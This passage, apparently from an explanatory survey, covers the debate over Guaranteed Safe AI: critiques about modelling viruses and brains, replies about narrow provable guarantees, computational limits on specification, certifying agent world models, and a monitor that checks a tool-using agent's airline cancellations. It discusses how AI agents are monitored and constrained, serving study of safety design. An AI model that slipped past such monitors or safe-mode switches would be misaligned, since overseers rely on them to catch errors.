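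Dickson adds that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Even a perfect model would need data about its starting state. Google researchers took years to map about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

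A comment published with Dickson's post replies that the actual proposals are narrower, since a DNA synthesiser could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens without anyone having to prove that an arbitrary sequence is harmless. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also replies to Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's critiques. In the wider discussion, defenders argue that a guarantee can be useful even if its model is not entirely accurate, as in cryptography and aircraft control. They also suggest monitoring for signs that the model is wrong and switching the system to a safe mode if they appear. Critics respond that advocates cite simple, closed domains to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general AI to explain why they are needed.

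Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers the limits on specifying correct behaviour to be fundamental, not just practical. One argument is that the problem of a system verifying the meaning of its own output is NP-complete even in simplified forms. This obstacle is weaker than it may sound, because finding a successor state in a causal action language is also NP-complete, and solvers still do it for many useful descriptions. Obtaining a correct specification is a more serious difficulty, because faster solvers do not remove it.

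*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that no agent can be uniformly reliable for all goals in a complex environment, but it also offers a way to certify individual transitions. The method gives an agent carefully designed tasks and infers from its behaviour whether it has an accurate internal model of a particular step, such as opening a door that everything else depends on. For certified steps, the agent's implied predictions are provably close to what happens.

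For tool-using agents, narrower proposals are more convincing. For example, a monitor between the agent and an airline's database can ensure that no cancellation goes through without an earlier check for flown flights, without needing a model of passengers or aircraft. It can also check that a passenger gave illness as the reason for cancelling, but not that the passenger is ill.
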